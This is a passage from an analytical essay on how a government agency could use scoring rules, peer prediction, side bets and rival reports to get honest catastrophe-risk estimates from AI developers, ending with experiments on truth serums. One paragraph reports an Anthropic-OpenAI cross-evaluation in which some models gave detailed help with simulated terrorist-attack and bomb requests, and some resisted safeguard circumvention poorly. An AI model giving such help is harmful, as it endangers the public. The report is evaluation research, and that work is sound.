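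Suppose the agency uses the quadratic rule and scores the report once it knows whether the catastrophe happened. Leaving out fixed fees, it pays B(2xr − r²), where B is the payment scale and x is 1 after a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. A developer that believes the probability is p expects this payment, minus its premium, to average

B(2pr − r²) − wLr

As r rises, this amount changes at the rate 2B(p − r) − wL. The rate is zero, and the developer does best, when

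r = p − wL/(2B)

If this formula gives a negative number, the developer reports zero. Otherwise it reports a lower risk than it believes whenever w is above zero, however large B is.

Understating the risk by an amount d saves wLd in premium and costs Bd² in expected reward. Halving the lie halves the saving but cuts the cost to a quarter, so a small enough lie is always profitable. Raising B makes the most profitable lie smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

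### How much money would be at stake

Suppose a developer believes the risk of a $1 trillion loss is 1%, and the agency will tolerate an error of 0.1 percentage points, so the developer may report 0.9%. Under the quadratic rule, B must be wL divided by twice the tolerated error, or 500 times wL. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report satisfies B(p − r)/[r(1 − r)] = wL, so B must be about 8.9 times wL.

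| Own-report weight | Scoring rule | Payment scale needed | Payment lost after a catastrophe by reporting 0.9% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic | $500 trillion | $990 billion |
| 1 | Logarithmic | $8.9 trillion | $940 billion |
| 1/100 | Quadratic | $5 trillion | $9.9 billion |
| 1/100 | Logarithmic | $89 billion | $9.4 billion |

With a weight of 1 and a quadratic scale below $50 trillion, the developer would simply report zero.

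The logarithmic rule puts almost as much money at stake, as the last column shows, even though it looks far cheaper. Every smooth proper scoring rule has this problem. Under a proper rule, someone who believes 0.9% does best by reporting 0.9%. A developer that believes 1% thinks the catastrophe only slightly more likely than that person does. For this small difference to outweigh the premium the developer would save by reporting 0.9%, the report must have an enormous effect on what the developer receives if the catastrophe happens.

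The agency can choose who owes the money by adding sums that depend on the outcome but not on the report. With a weight of 1 and no such sums, a developer that reported 0.9% under the quadratic rule would pay $40 billion after a year without a catastrophe and receive $9 trillion after a catastrophe. The government would then owe nine times the insured loss to the company that may have caused it. If the agency instead set the sums so that a report of 1% led to no payment either way after a catastrophe, a developer that had reported 0.9% would owe $990 billion. A company that could pay that much would hardly need insurance, because the government could make it pay for the damage.

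A weight of 1/100 brings this debt down to $9.9 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay. But the developer's knowledge then has very little effect on its premium. If the developer found something alarming and raised its reported estimate from 1% to 3%, its premium of about $10 billion would rise by only $200 million.

Scoring the report against other reports reduces the payments. Lehmann describes rules that compare a forecast with the average of other people's forecasts, which is available as soon as the survey closes. That average becomes x in the formula above. The agency needs the same payment scale as before, but the average never jumps to 100% as an outcome does. With a scale of $500 trillion, the developer's payment changes by about $9 billion for each change of 0.1 percentage points in the others' average. However, the developer now starts from what it expects the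 others to say and reports a somewhat lower figure. Information that only the developer has hardly affects its report.

### When the answer is yes or no

In the alarming-test example, a developer puts the chance of an alarm at its peer at 43% if its own test raised an alarm and 24% if it did not. These are its only two possible estimates, so it cannot lie by a small amount. Under the logarithmic peer prediction rule, hiding an alarm lowers its expected reward by 0.087B. If reporting the alarm would add $1 billion to its premium, the agency can make honesty more profitable by setting B above $1 billion divided by 0.087, or about $11.5 billion. This is the case in which Trout's larger payments can work, and developers can collect them without waiting for a catastrophe.

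The payments would still be very large. Suppose the agency sets the fixed fee so that honest developers break even on average. A developer then receives $3.6 billion if it and its peer both report no alarm, but pays $9.5 billion if it reports no alarm and its peer reports an alarm. An honest developer with a quiet test has a 24% chance of that loss. Scaling up the payments also makes it more attractive for both developers to always report "no alarm", since each would earn $3.6 billion more than by being honest, in addition to what it saves on premiums.

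Jurca and Faltings set payments to offset what a reviewer could gain elsewhere by lying. The designer chooses how much more an honest report must earn on average than a false one, and every payment grows in proportion to that margin. In their example, a website pays a customer who reviews a plumber $1.54 for a good review and $2.62 for a bad one, provided another customer's review matches. With these payments, she earns $1 more on average by being honest, whether her experience was good or bad. If the plumber offered her $50 for false praise, the website would have to multiply both payments by a little more than 50.

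Payments under Jurca and Faltings's rule for resisting collusion scale the same way. With six developers and a margin of $1 billion, the agency would pay each honest developer an average of $1.5 billion per question. The total, about $9 billion, is more than the $6 billion the agency would lose if all six hid an alarm. Jurca and Faltings rule out negative payments because a website usually can't fine its reviewers. A government could recover the money by charging every developer an entry fee, but some developers would then lose money in any given year.

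The designer also needs a limit on how much a respondent could gain by lying. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) studies a survey about something sensitive, such as whether the respondent has AIDS. Each respondent has a private cost of being honest, and the payments must exceed that cost for nearly everyone. If the costs have no upper limit, no finite payment will persuade everyone to take part and answer honestly.

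The reward scale needed also depends on how well one developer's evidence predicts another's. If the agency can compare the developer only with outsiders who have the weak public evidence described earlier, hiding an alarm costs the developer 0.0042 per unit of B, and the scale needed to offset $1 billion rises to about $240 billion. If the hidden fact doesn't help to predict anyone else's answer, no scale is large enough.

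The agency also can't turn a probability into a yes-or-no fact by asking whether the risk is above 1%. The fixed cost of lying comes from the gap between 24% and 43%, but developers' estimates of catastrophe risk could fall anywhere, so a developer that believes the risk is 1.01% could claim it is below 1% at almost no cost.

### Side bets and unlimited liability

The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in papers from 1985 and 1988 that such incentives need not cost the designer anything on average. In their auctions, the seller doesn't know what each buyer would pay but knows how the buyers' valuations are correlated. Each answer a buyer can give comes with a bet on the other buyers' reports. The bet breaks even on average if the buyer's answer is honest and loses money on average if it isn't, and the seller can raise the stakes until lying is never profitable. Buyers then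 reveal what they know, and the seller captures the whole benefit of the sale.

The same method can be applied to the alarming-test example. A developer that reports "no alarm" must accept a bet in which it pays about $4.0 billion if its peer reports an alarm and receives about $1.3 billion if its peer does not. If its own test was quiet, it expects to break even. If it is hiding an alarm, it thinks its peer is more likely to report one and expects to lose $1 billion, which cancels the saving on its premium. Slightly higher stakes would make honest reporting strictly better.

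This method can't elicit a probability by betting on whether the catastrophe happens, because it requires that no respondent's beliefs be a weighted average of the beliefs that go with other answers (convex independence). Since 1% is the average of 0.5% and 1.5%, any bet that loses money on average both for people who believe 0.5% and for people who believe 1.5% must also lose money on average for someone who believes 1%, so no bet can break even only for her.

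Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon explain in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) that the condition usually holds when there are at least as many possible results to bet on as types of respondent. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the approach to infinitely many types in 1992. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), they showed that under a similar condition a limited menu of bets can leave each participant with as little surplus as the designer likes. In theory, an agency could therefore come close to covering a full range of probabilities, but the bets would have to be on something much more detailed than a yes-or-no event.

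Economists have long found these results implausible. Lopomo and colleagues point out that the results imply private information is often worth nothing to the person who holds it. They list reasons the method may fail in practice, including risk aversion, collusion, budget constraints and limited liability (a cap on how much a participant can lose).

Limited liability caps what a developer can lose on the bet above. If the cap is $1 billion, the bet can deter the developer from hiding an alarm only if hiding it saves less than about $250 million. Developers too small to pay for a catastrophe may therefore also be too small to cover a large enough bet. The agency could avoid charging anyone for a lost bet by paying two developers $2.3 billion each when both report an alarm. But both would then profit by always reporting an alarm, because the payment is larger than the $1 billion increase in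 the premium.

Two developers could also defeat the original bet by colluding. If both always report "no alarm", each collects $1.3 billion and saves on its premiums. A risk-averse developer would also dislike a 24% chance of losing $4 billion when it answers honestly. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) mentions the criticism that Crémer and McLean's buyers decide whether to take part based only on their average gain. In Trout's scheme, a developer could avoid the bet only by giving up training new frontier models.

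The agency must also know what the developer believes about its peers. If the agency assumes that developers start from a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, a developer that starts from 5% loses only about $180 million on average by hiding an alarm, so it hides the alarm and keeps most of the $1 billion. Lopomo and colleagues prove that Crémer and McLean's result holds under small uncertainty about people's beliefs but fails when the uncertainty is large enough. People disagree so widely about AI risk that an agency's uncertainty would probably be large enough for the result to fail.

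### Removing the report from the premium

The agency could cancel the developer's interest in a low estimate instead of outbidding it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty the forecaster's best policy only if it deducts whatever she gains from the mayor's decision.

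For a developer, this means refunding whatever its own report adds to its premium. This is equivalent to setting w to zero, which is Trout's other answer to underreporting. The agency can calculate the refund exactly, because it sets the premium and knows how much each report contributes. Where the outcome is observable and the developer can collect the reward, the premium then gives it no reason to lie, and even a small reward makes an honest report its best choice.

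Developers also have reasons besides the premium to report low. Let K be the cost to the developer, excluding its premium, of raising its reported probability by one unit. K replaces wL in the formula, so the best report is p − K/(2B). If each extra percentage point costs the developer $100 million, K is $10 billion. The agency would then need a scale of $5 trillion under the quadratic rule or $89 billion under the logarithmic rule, the same as with a weight of 1/100.

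Lawsuits are one likely source of such costs. After an accident too small for the government's cover, victims could cite a high estimate as evidence that the company knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. The agency could keep the answers secret and publish only a combined estimate. Ghosh and colleagues also add random noise to the published result, so that it reveals little about any single answer. Their method assumes that respondents trust whoever runs the survey. A developer would also need to trust that no court or legislature could obtain its answer later, which would probably require a law protecting the answers.

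Investors may matter even more. If a company is worth $1 trillion and a leaked estimate lowers its value by 0.1%, its shareholders lose $1 billion, as much as the company would save by cutting a full-weight report by 0.1 percentage points. But investors don't always push estimates down. A company that has warned them about catastrophic risk, as Anthropic did in its IPO filing, might find it awkward to tell the government that the risk is negligible.

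Regulators create a different problem if they act on thresholds. Suppose any estimate of 1% or more triggers inspections and delays that cost the developer $1 billion. Even with a quadratic scale of $5 trillion, a developer that believes the risk is between 1% and about 2.4% would do best to report just under 1%. The agency could promise never to regulate based on the answers, but it would then have to ignore a developer that reported an alarming risk.

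Boutilier's solution requires the agency to know all these stakes, and it can only guess most of them. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that when the stakes are unknown, no payment rule with a finite budget can guarantee the decision that honest reports would have produced, even if the designer can observe the outcome and change how the reports determine the decision. For small stakes, the unavoidable distortion grows at least in proportion to the stakes divided by the budget. It is also greater when the decision responds more strongly to people's beliefs.

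In their example, a city spends between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on the average estimate of 20 experts, and has $5 million to pay them. Under their proposed payment rule, an expert who secretly earned 0.1% of the city's spending would overstate the chance of a flood by six percentage points. The rule concentrates incentives where reports most influence the decision, and for some kinds of decision it performs nearly as well as any rule can. It also raised a lender's profits in a simulation based on loan data from Uganda. But a lender can afford payments that are large compared with what a person gains by recommending a bad borrower, whereas an agency would struggle to offer comparably large payments to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

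Wüthrich and colleagues are more optimistic about respondents who have no stake of their own and would have to be bribed to misreport. A large enough finite budget can then prevent bribery completely, because the bribe needed to change a report exceeds what the change is worth to the briber. This supports Trout's preference for independent experts, as long as they don't hope to work for a developer later.

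The industry-wide fee scale could also make a developer's premium depend on its own report again. To set w to zero, the agency would have to calculate a separate scale for each developer from everyone else's answers. Even then, the independent experts would see the published fees and might revise their own estimates at the next survey. Suppose a developer's report makes up 1/100 of its rivals' scales, and the experts raise their later estimates by half of any increase they see. If the experts' estimates make up nearly all of the developer's own scale, its report has an effective weight of about 1/200 in that scale, with a year's delay. With a $1 trillion loss, keeping the developer's error to 0.1 percentage points would still take a quadratic scale of about $2.5 trillion. Its report would also still affect its rivals' fees, which gives it a reason to overstate the risk.

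## Theory: asking developers about their rivals' risk

If the agency leaves out a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, the fee depends partly on its competitors' estimates. The developer can no longer save money by understating its own risk, but it can raise a competitor's fee by overstating that competitor's risk. What the developer knows about itself also stops affecting its own fee. Suppose it discovers that one of its safety filters has been off for months. Trout's sample question covers any AI trained on a given amount of compute, so an honest developer would report a higher risk. That report would raise the fees of all its rivals but not its own.

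The survey could instead ask about each company by name. Suppose there are four developers, A, B, C and D. Each estimates the risk of the other three, and the agency sets each developer's premium from its three rivals' estimates.

### Why the dilemma does not stop at honesty

Trout expects developers to break any agreement to report low, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the honest estimate for each of four developers is 1%, so each should pay $10 billion. If all four report 0.2% instead, each pays $2 billion. Suppose a developer also gains 10 cents for every dollar added to a rival's premium, because the rival has to raise its prices or train fewer models. A developer that breaks the agreement and reports 4% for all three rivals adds about $12.7 billion to each of their premiums and gains $3.8 billion in total, while its own premium stays at $2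 billion.

So the developer does have a reason to break the agreement, but it also has a reason to report more than the true risk, since an honest 1% would gain it only $800 million. If all four developers reason this way and the agency accepts no report above 4%, each pays $40 billion. A careful developer then pays as much as a reckless one, because rivals report 4% for both.

Rewards for accuracy run into the same trouble as before, with the sign reversed. Let g be what a developer gains per dollar of a rival's premium, and w the weight of its report in the rival's rate. Under the quadratic rule, a developer that believes the rival's risk is p does best to report

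p + gwL/(2B)

where L is the insured loss and B the payment scale. With g at 0.1 and w at 1/3, keeping the exaggeration to 0.1 percentage points takes a scale of about $17 trillion for each rival. That is a thirtieth of the $500 trillion needed when a developer's report fully determines its own premium, but it is still unaffordable.

The 10 cents is invented, and the real figure could be much smaller, because a developer might worry that a high estimate of a rival's risk would bring stricter rules for the whole industry. If the developer owns shares in the rival, g could even be negative, and the developer would then understate the rival's risk.

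### Mean, median and trimmed mean

The agency could try to discard exaggerated reports. Suppose B, C and D honestly put A's risk at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. With only three reports this leaves the median, so the table also shows the results when two independent respondents add reports of 0.9% and 1.1%. All figures in the table are A's premium in billions of dollars.

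| Who reports 4% for A | Mean, three rivals | Median, three rivals | Mean, with outsiders | Median, with outsiders | Trimmed mean, with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 19.3 | 10 | 15.6 | 10 | 10 |
| C and D | 29.3 | 40 | 21.6 | 11 | 20 |
| B, C and D | 40 | 40 | 28 | 40 | 30.3 |

The median limits the effect of one exaggerated report. Even if B, which has the lowest honest estimate, reports 4%, the median of the three rivals' reports rises only to 1.2%. But medians and trimmed means are useful when most reports are honest, and here all three rivals have the same reason to exaggerate. Under the median, reporting 4% can never lower A's premium and sometimes raises it, so without a reward for accuracy, each rival may as well do it. If all three do, A's premium rises to $40 billion without any collusion.

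These methods also discard good information. Suppose D has found a serious flaw in A's model and honestly reports a 4% risk. The median and the trimmed mean both leave A's premium at $10 billion, so the agency ignores D's discovery, even though it asked the rivals because one of them might have unusual knowledge.

### Rules that let firms set each other's charges

Economists have designed rules that use what firms know about each other. One is the compensation mechanism, from Varian's (1994) *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*. Suppose a factory's smoke costs the laundry next door $3 per tonne, and both firms know this but the regulator does not.

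1. Each firm announces a figure for the harm per tonne.
2. The regulator sets the factory's tax at the laundry's figure and the laundry's compensation at the factory's figure. The factory also pays a small penalty if the two figures differ.
3. The factory decides how much to produce.

The factory wants to match the laundry's figure to avoid the penalty. If both announce $5, the laundry gains $2 per tonne, so it would rather announce a lower tax and get more smoke. If both announce $1, the laundry loses $2 per tonne and would rather announce a higher tax. $3 is the only figure at which neither firm wants to change its answer.

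The mechanism assumes that both firms know the harm and that the laundry can predict how the factory will respond to a tax. Repeating the mechanism can relax these assumptions. The firms can reach the right tax without knowing each other's costs if the factory copies the laundry's last figure and the laundry keeps adjusting its own in whichever direction raises its profit.

The laundry doesn't exaggerate because a high tax would reduce its compensation. Rival developers don't have the same reason to hold back, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt the public, and B gains customers when A trains less. If the agency paid B for the harm that A's training does to B, the agency would learn mainly about B's lost business.

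In a variant for two competitors, each firm sets the price at which the other must sell, and each must serve every customer who comes. A firm that sets its rival's price too high gains the rival's customers but loses money on the extra sales, because its own price only just covers the cost of its last unit. A developer that won A's customers would normally sell to them at a profit, so it would not face the loss that restrains the firms in this variant.

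In 2002, Duggan and Roberts, in *Implementing the Efficient Allocation of Pollution*, found a simpler rule for a group of polluting firms. It treats the firms as if they stood in a circle:

1. Each firm orders a quantity of pollution for itself and forecasts its neighbour's order.
2. The regulator charges each firm a price per tonne equal to the damage that one more tonne would do. To calculate it, the regulator uses the neighbour's forecast in place of the firm's own order, so no firm can affect its own price.
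3. Each firm also pays a penalty for any error in its forecast.

Suppose there are three firms, and one more tonne does $1 of damage for every tonne they emit in total. Another tonne is worth $40 to each firm, minus $1 for every tonne it already emits. If every firm orders 10 tonnes and forecasts 10 for its neighbour, the price is $30, which is what another tonne is worth to each firm. Duggan and Roberts prove that the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium.

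The basic model assumes that firms don't care what their neighbours pay. If a firm forecasts that its neighbour will order 15 tonnes and the neighbour orders 10, the neighbour's bill rises by $50. With a penalty of $1 per tonne of error, the false forecast costs the firm only $5, so a firm that gains more than 10 cents from each extra dollar its neighbour pays would lie. The regulator can fix this by raising the penalty, because it sees the neighbour's actual order.

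However, Duggan and Roberts assume that the regulator knows the damage and can observe each firm's emissions, while the firms know how much pollution is worth to one another. With AI, Trout's agency would need the rivals to tell it about the damage, and it would have nothing to compare their answers with. The rule could help the agency forecast how much compute each developer will use next year, but not how likely that compute is to cause a catastrophe.

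Duggan and Roberts also adapt the rule so that two neighbours forecast each firm's order and no two firms can both profit by colluding. They don't extend this result to larger groups, and four developers could easily collude.

### What one developer can see of another

Small-business owners who ranked their neighbours in a field experiment in India could see one another at work. AI developers keep most of their work secret, although Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour in June and early July 2025.

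Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models through the programming interface open to any paying developer, with some external safety filters relaxed. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were worse, and often gave detailed help with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks or make bombs. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models followed their operators' instructions very well, but resisted attempts to get around their safeguards less well than o3 and o4-mini did.

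These are useful findings that a company might not have published about itself. But Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the models' private reasoning, and neither company tested the other's unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests ended, so a survey answer based on the tests would soon have been out of date. The tests also didn't cover security, internal use of AI or past incidents, which account for much of a developer's private information.

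An honest rival can also assess a developer's models unfairly by accident. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of Anthropic's test conversations, and Bowman and colleagues attribute these mistakes almost entirely to running the models in software built for Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were looking for what models might try to do, not estimating how likely that behavior was in the real world, and neither had the evidence to put a probability on a catastrophe caused by the other.

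The rivals also did not always have free access to each other's public models. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over violations of its terms of service. A developer that can cut off a rival's access has some control over what that rival can report about it.

The two companies discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that they had come close to a deal. It would have been legally binding, but according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* it excluded unreleased models and both sides promised not to keep data from the tests. The companies would therefore have seen only each other's commercial models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes continuing negotiations, but Ehsan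 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says the deal fell through at the contract stage.

An outside evaluator could run most of the same tests without gaining from a rival's higher premium. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. They would know far more than any competitor, but the agency would need a guarantee that they could speak freely. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what these evaluators publish.

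### Retaliation and truces

Cooperation is hard in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, but in a yearly survey developers can punish a company that breaks an agreement.

In the four-firm example, a developer that breaks the agreement to report 0.2% gains $3.8 billion that year. If its rivals respond by reporting 4% for everyone the next year, its premium rises from $2 billion to $40 billion. It gains $11.4 billion from its rivals' higher premiums, so it ends that year $26.6 billion worse off than under the agreement. That loss is seven times what it gained by breaking the agreement, so it would do better to keep reporting 0.2%.

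A truce is even easier to keep if developers care less about their rivals' costs. If a developer gains only one cent from each dollar of its rivals' costs, breaking the agreement earns it $380 million, while the year of retaliation costs it about $37 billion. The exclusion rule therefore probably leads to exaggeration if developers distrust one another or expect the survey to end soon, and to underreporting if they expect to keep answering it. In a truce, each developer keeps its own premium low by being lenient toward its rivals, which restores the incentive the rule was supposed to remove.

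The largest developers already have regular contact. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes joint work on safety problems, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They have good reasons to discuss safety, and nothing suggests that they would use these meetings to fix survey answers. But each can learn what the others think of its models and complain about it. A proposed American law would also exempt them from antitrust rules when they share information about loss of control and cyber or biological threats, according to Asianet Newsable. The survey would cover the same subjects, so investigators would find it hard to tell a safety warning from an agreement on survey answers.

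### Anonymity, caps and payment for agreement

Anonymous answers make a truce harder to enforce. If only three rivals set A's premium and it jumps, A knows that one of them has broken the agreement. If the three are among 100 respondents with equal weight, one rival's switch from 0.2% to 4% adds only $380 million, and A could easily mistake this for a change in the outsiders' views. Developers could still show one another copies of their answers, but the copies would prove nothing if the agency let everyone secretly change their answers before the deadline. But secrecy also protects a developer that exaggerates a rival's risk, because the rival doesn't know whom to punish.

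A cap on influence limits both problems. Suppose the outsiders estimate A's risk at 1%, and the agency gives them 80% of the weight and the three rivals 20%. It also treats rivals' reports below 0.5% as 0.5% and those above 2% as 2%. A full truce then lowers A's premium only to $9 billion, and exaggeration by all three rivals raises it only to $12 billion. But if D honestly reports 4% because of a flaw it has found, while B and C report 1%, A pays only about $670 million more, compared with $10 billion more under an uncapped average of the three rivals.

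The agency could also pay rivals according to how well their reports predict the independent respondents' answers. In the earlier example with tests that raise alarms, suppose D's test of A's model raised no alarm. Falsely reporting one would add $1 billion to A's premium and so earn D $100 million. If the independent respondents have run the same test, a payment scale of about $1.3 billion is enough to make the lie unprofitable. If they have only the weaker public evidence, the scale has to be about $25 billion.

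Preventing a truce costs more. If D and A each hide an alarm about the other, D could save a full $1 billion on its own premium. With outsiders who have only the public evidence, the agency would then need a scale of $240 billion, the same as if D were reporting on itself.

The agency could more safely use a rival's report to decide whom to inspect. D would tell the agency what it had found wrong with A's model, and the agency would check before changing A's premium. It could pay D if inspectors confirm the flaw and charge D for the inspection if they find nothing. D would have to reveal evidence instead of just a number, but the evidence would concern A's secrets rather than its own.

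## Laboratory and online experiments on truth serums

Even when a payment rule has an honest equilibrium, people may settle on a different one and answer dishonestly. In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on which equilibrium people choose under peer prediction, reported in *Trick or Treat*.

Researchers recruited more than 3,000 American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that gives out two kinds of sweets, and each child secretly receives one at random. There are two types of house, with different mixes of sweets, and the children don't know which type they are visiting. A clown then asks each child which kind they received and pays them based on their own claim and the other children's claims.

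Groups of three or four people played this game for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims from earlier rounds. Each person earned $1 for taking part, plus their average winnings per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50.

Players might lie because, in one of the paper's sample payment tables, each earns $1.50 a round if everyone always claims the first kind of sweet, whereas honest players average $0.91. Under rules that paid more for this kind of coordination, most players ended up making the same claim whatever they had received. Another 411 people played alone for a fixed payment, and most were consistently honest.

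Gao and colleagues also tested rules of the kind that Jurca and Faltings designed to discourage unanimous answers. In one sample table for four players, each earns $0.15 if they all make the same claim and an average of $0.50 if they are honest. These rules stopped players from all making the same claim but didn't make the players honest. Similarly, if an agency made silence unprofitable for six developers, they might stop staying silent but still not give honest estimates.

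The experiment gave the flat fee an advantage, because telling the truth took no effort. Kong and colleagues add that the players saw the payments but nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have every reason to do. Lehmann points out that the players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate. He thinks a practical survey could avoid this, but a yearly survey of the same few developers could not. The honesty of the flat-fee players is also weak evidence that developers would be honest, since the players had nothing to gain by lying, while a developer paid a flat fee could still save on its premium by understating its risk.

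### The promise that honesty pays

The study Trout cited in support of the truth serum, by Weaver and Prelec (2013), had much more encouraging results. According to Lehmann's review, it consisted of five randomised trials, most of which asked people which names and technical terms they recognised. Some items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise those was mistaken or lying. One group received a flat fee and another received payments based on the Bayesian truth serum. In all but one trial, Weaver and Prelec told the second group that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how the rule worked.

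People who heard this promise claimed to recognise fewer items and were better at spotting the invented ones. In some trials, Weaver and Prelec also paid a small sum for every item a person claimed to recognise, whether or not it existed. People on a flat fee then claimed to recognise more of the invented items, but this effect almost disappeared among those who also heard the promise. Their position was somewhat like a developer's, because honesty cost them money, but the sums were small.

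In their fifth trial, Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. In an earlier experiment, Barrage and Lee (2010) had students vote on whether to donate funds to a public good. Both studies compared real decisions with hypothetical ones, then repeated the hypothetical question with a promise that honest answers would earn more money.

| Study | Real decision | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the promise |
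|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The promise removed about 90% of the exaggeration in the first study but only 37% in the second. Barrage and Lee got an equally large improvement by warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity. They also found that the promise worked only on women and on inexperienced participants. A developer would probably have experienced people answer the survey.

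Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people online to report the results of coin flips and dice rolls, and paid more for heads and high numbers, so that people had a reason to lie. They told some participants that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling and information", and that the top-scoring third would receive an extra 50 cents. This reduced false reports. Another group also saw its scores after each answer, which made little difference.

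The truth serum itself gave these participants no reason to be honest, because one person's coin flip contains no information about anyone else's. If everyone else is honest, about half report heads and everyone predicts half, so reporting heads and reporting tails both score ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. The improvement must have come from what Frank and colleagues told people about the algorithm.

Lehmann makes this objection to most experiments on the truth serum, which use what he calls the intimidation method. Researchers tell respondents that honesty will earn them the most but don't explain the payment rule. He compares this to the bogus pipeline, in which psychologists tell people they are connected to a lie detector. The method works well, in his view, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than any actual payment rule. But as long as respondents believe what they are told, it makes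 no difference whether the researchers then apply the truth serum or some other formula.

The method has had smaller effects on professionals and on questions that nobody can check. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and made donations to charity on their behalf. Those told that the truth serum rewards honesty admitted slightly more. The researchers also asked how many of the psychologists' guilty colleagues would admit it, so they evidently expected some people to lie. The truth serum is guaranteed to reward honesty only if everyone else is honest, so Lehmann argues that it could not have been rewarding honesty in this survey. In a 2022 study by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, promising to reward honesty made no difference to what people said about their own health, well-being and language skills.

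When its assumptions fail, the Bayesian truth serum can reward two answers and penalise the one between them. In a 2019 survey, Zhou and colleagues asked energy experts for long-term price forecasts in broad bands and used the serum to score them. According to Lehmann, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well, while those who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have received a negative score. A survey of AI risk could similarly penalise the answer "1% to 5%" while rewarding the answers on either side.

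### Trials that showed people how the rule pays

In their third trial, Weaver and Prelec did not promise participants that honest answers would score best. Participants saw their truth-serum scores update after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on. Lehmann accepts this as evidence that the scoring rule itself encourages honesty. However, participants needed a long series of scored answers to learn from. An agency cannot calculate truth-serum scores until a survey closes, so a developer answering an annual survey would get feedback only once a year.

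In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) designed a payment rule simple enough to explain in full. The surveyor asks a yes-or-no question and announces the share of yes answers it expects. Anyone who says yes earns the actual share minus the announced share, multiplied by a fixed sum. Anyone who says no earns the announced share minus the actual share, multiplied by the same sum. If the surveyor announces 30% and 40% say yes, each person who said yes gains 10 cents per dollar of the fixed sum, and each person who said no loses 10 cents per dollar. People whose own experience was "yes" should expect more yes answers than the surveyor announced, so they do best to answer yes. The surveyor cancels all payments if everyone gives the same answer.

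Their first experiment tested whether peer betting makes people work for information. Participants had to identify which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had chosen. They could guess, or complete an extra unpaid task to draw a marble from the chosen box. Paying for correct answers raised the share of people who did the extra work by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that increase, even though it paid people only according to one another's answers. This is encouraging for an agency that wants developers to search their own records, but a short online task takes much less effort than searching months of test logs.

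The second experiment was a health survey during the pandemic that asked about breaches of the official guidance, such as standing less than six feet from someone in a queue. More people admitted breaches under peer betting than under a flat fee, and Lehmann puts the increase at 10%. Baillon and colleagues ruled out the possibility that seeing the announced share had merely influenced people's answers. They could not check the answers, but more admissions are what they would expect if people had become more honest.

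Neither experiment paid anyone to lie. In the underlying theory, larger rewards can overcome people's discomfort with an honest answer, but the health survey tested only mild embarrassment. A developer might need a much larger reward. In the earlier example, 30% of tests raise an alarm. With a large group of honest respondents, a developer that has seen an alarm expects 43% of them to report one. It expects to gain 13% of the fixed sum if it reports its own alarm and to lose the same amount if it hides it. If hiding the alarm saves $1 billion in premiums, the fixed sum must be at least $3.75 billion to offset that saving.

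The rule also depends on the announced share. As under peer prediction, a developer that thinks only 5% of models are dangerous would earn more by hiding its alarm, because it expects only 28% of the others to report one, less than the announced 30%. With only six developers, each answer also makes up a sixth of the share that determines the payment, so a developer whose test raised no alarm expects to gain 6% of the fixed sum by reporting a false one and less than 1% by telling the truth. The agency can prevent this by leaving each developer's own answer out of the share.

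The evidence for this kind of rule is still mixed. Lehmann reports that a very similar scheme, the Bayesian market, did not make answers more truthful in another 2025 study. Participants in the health survey also said they understood the peer-betting version less well than the ordinary one.

### Reciprocal scoring

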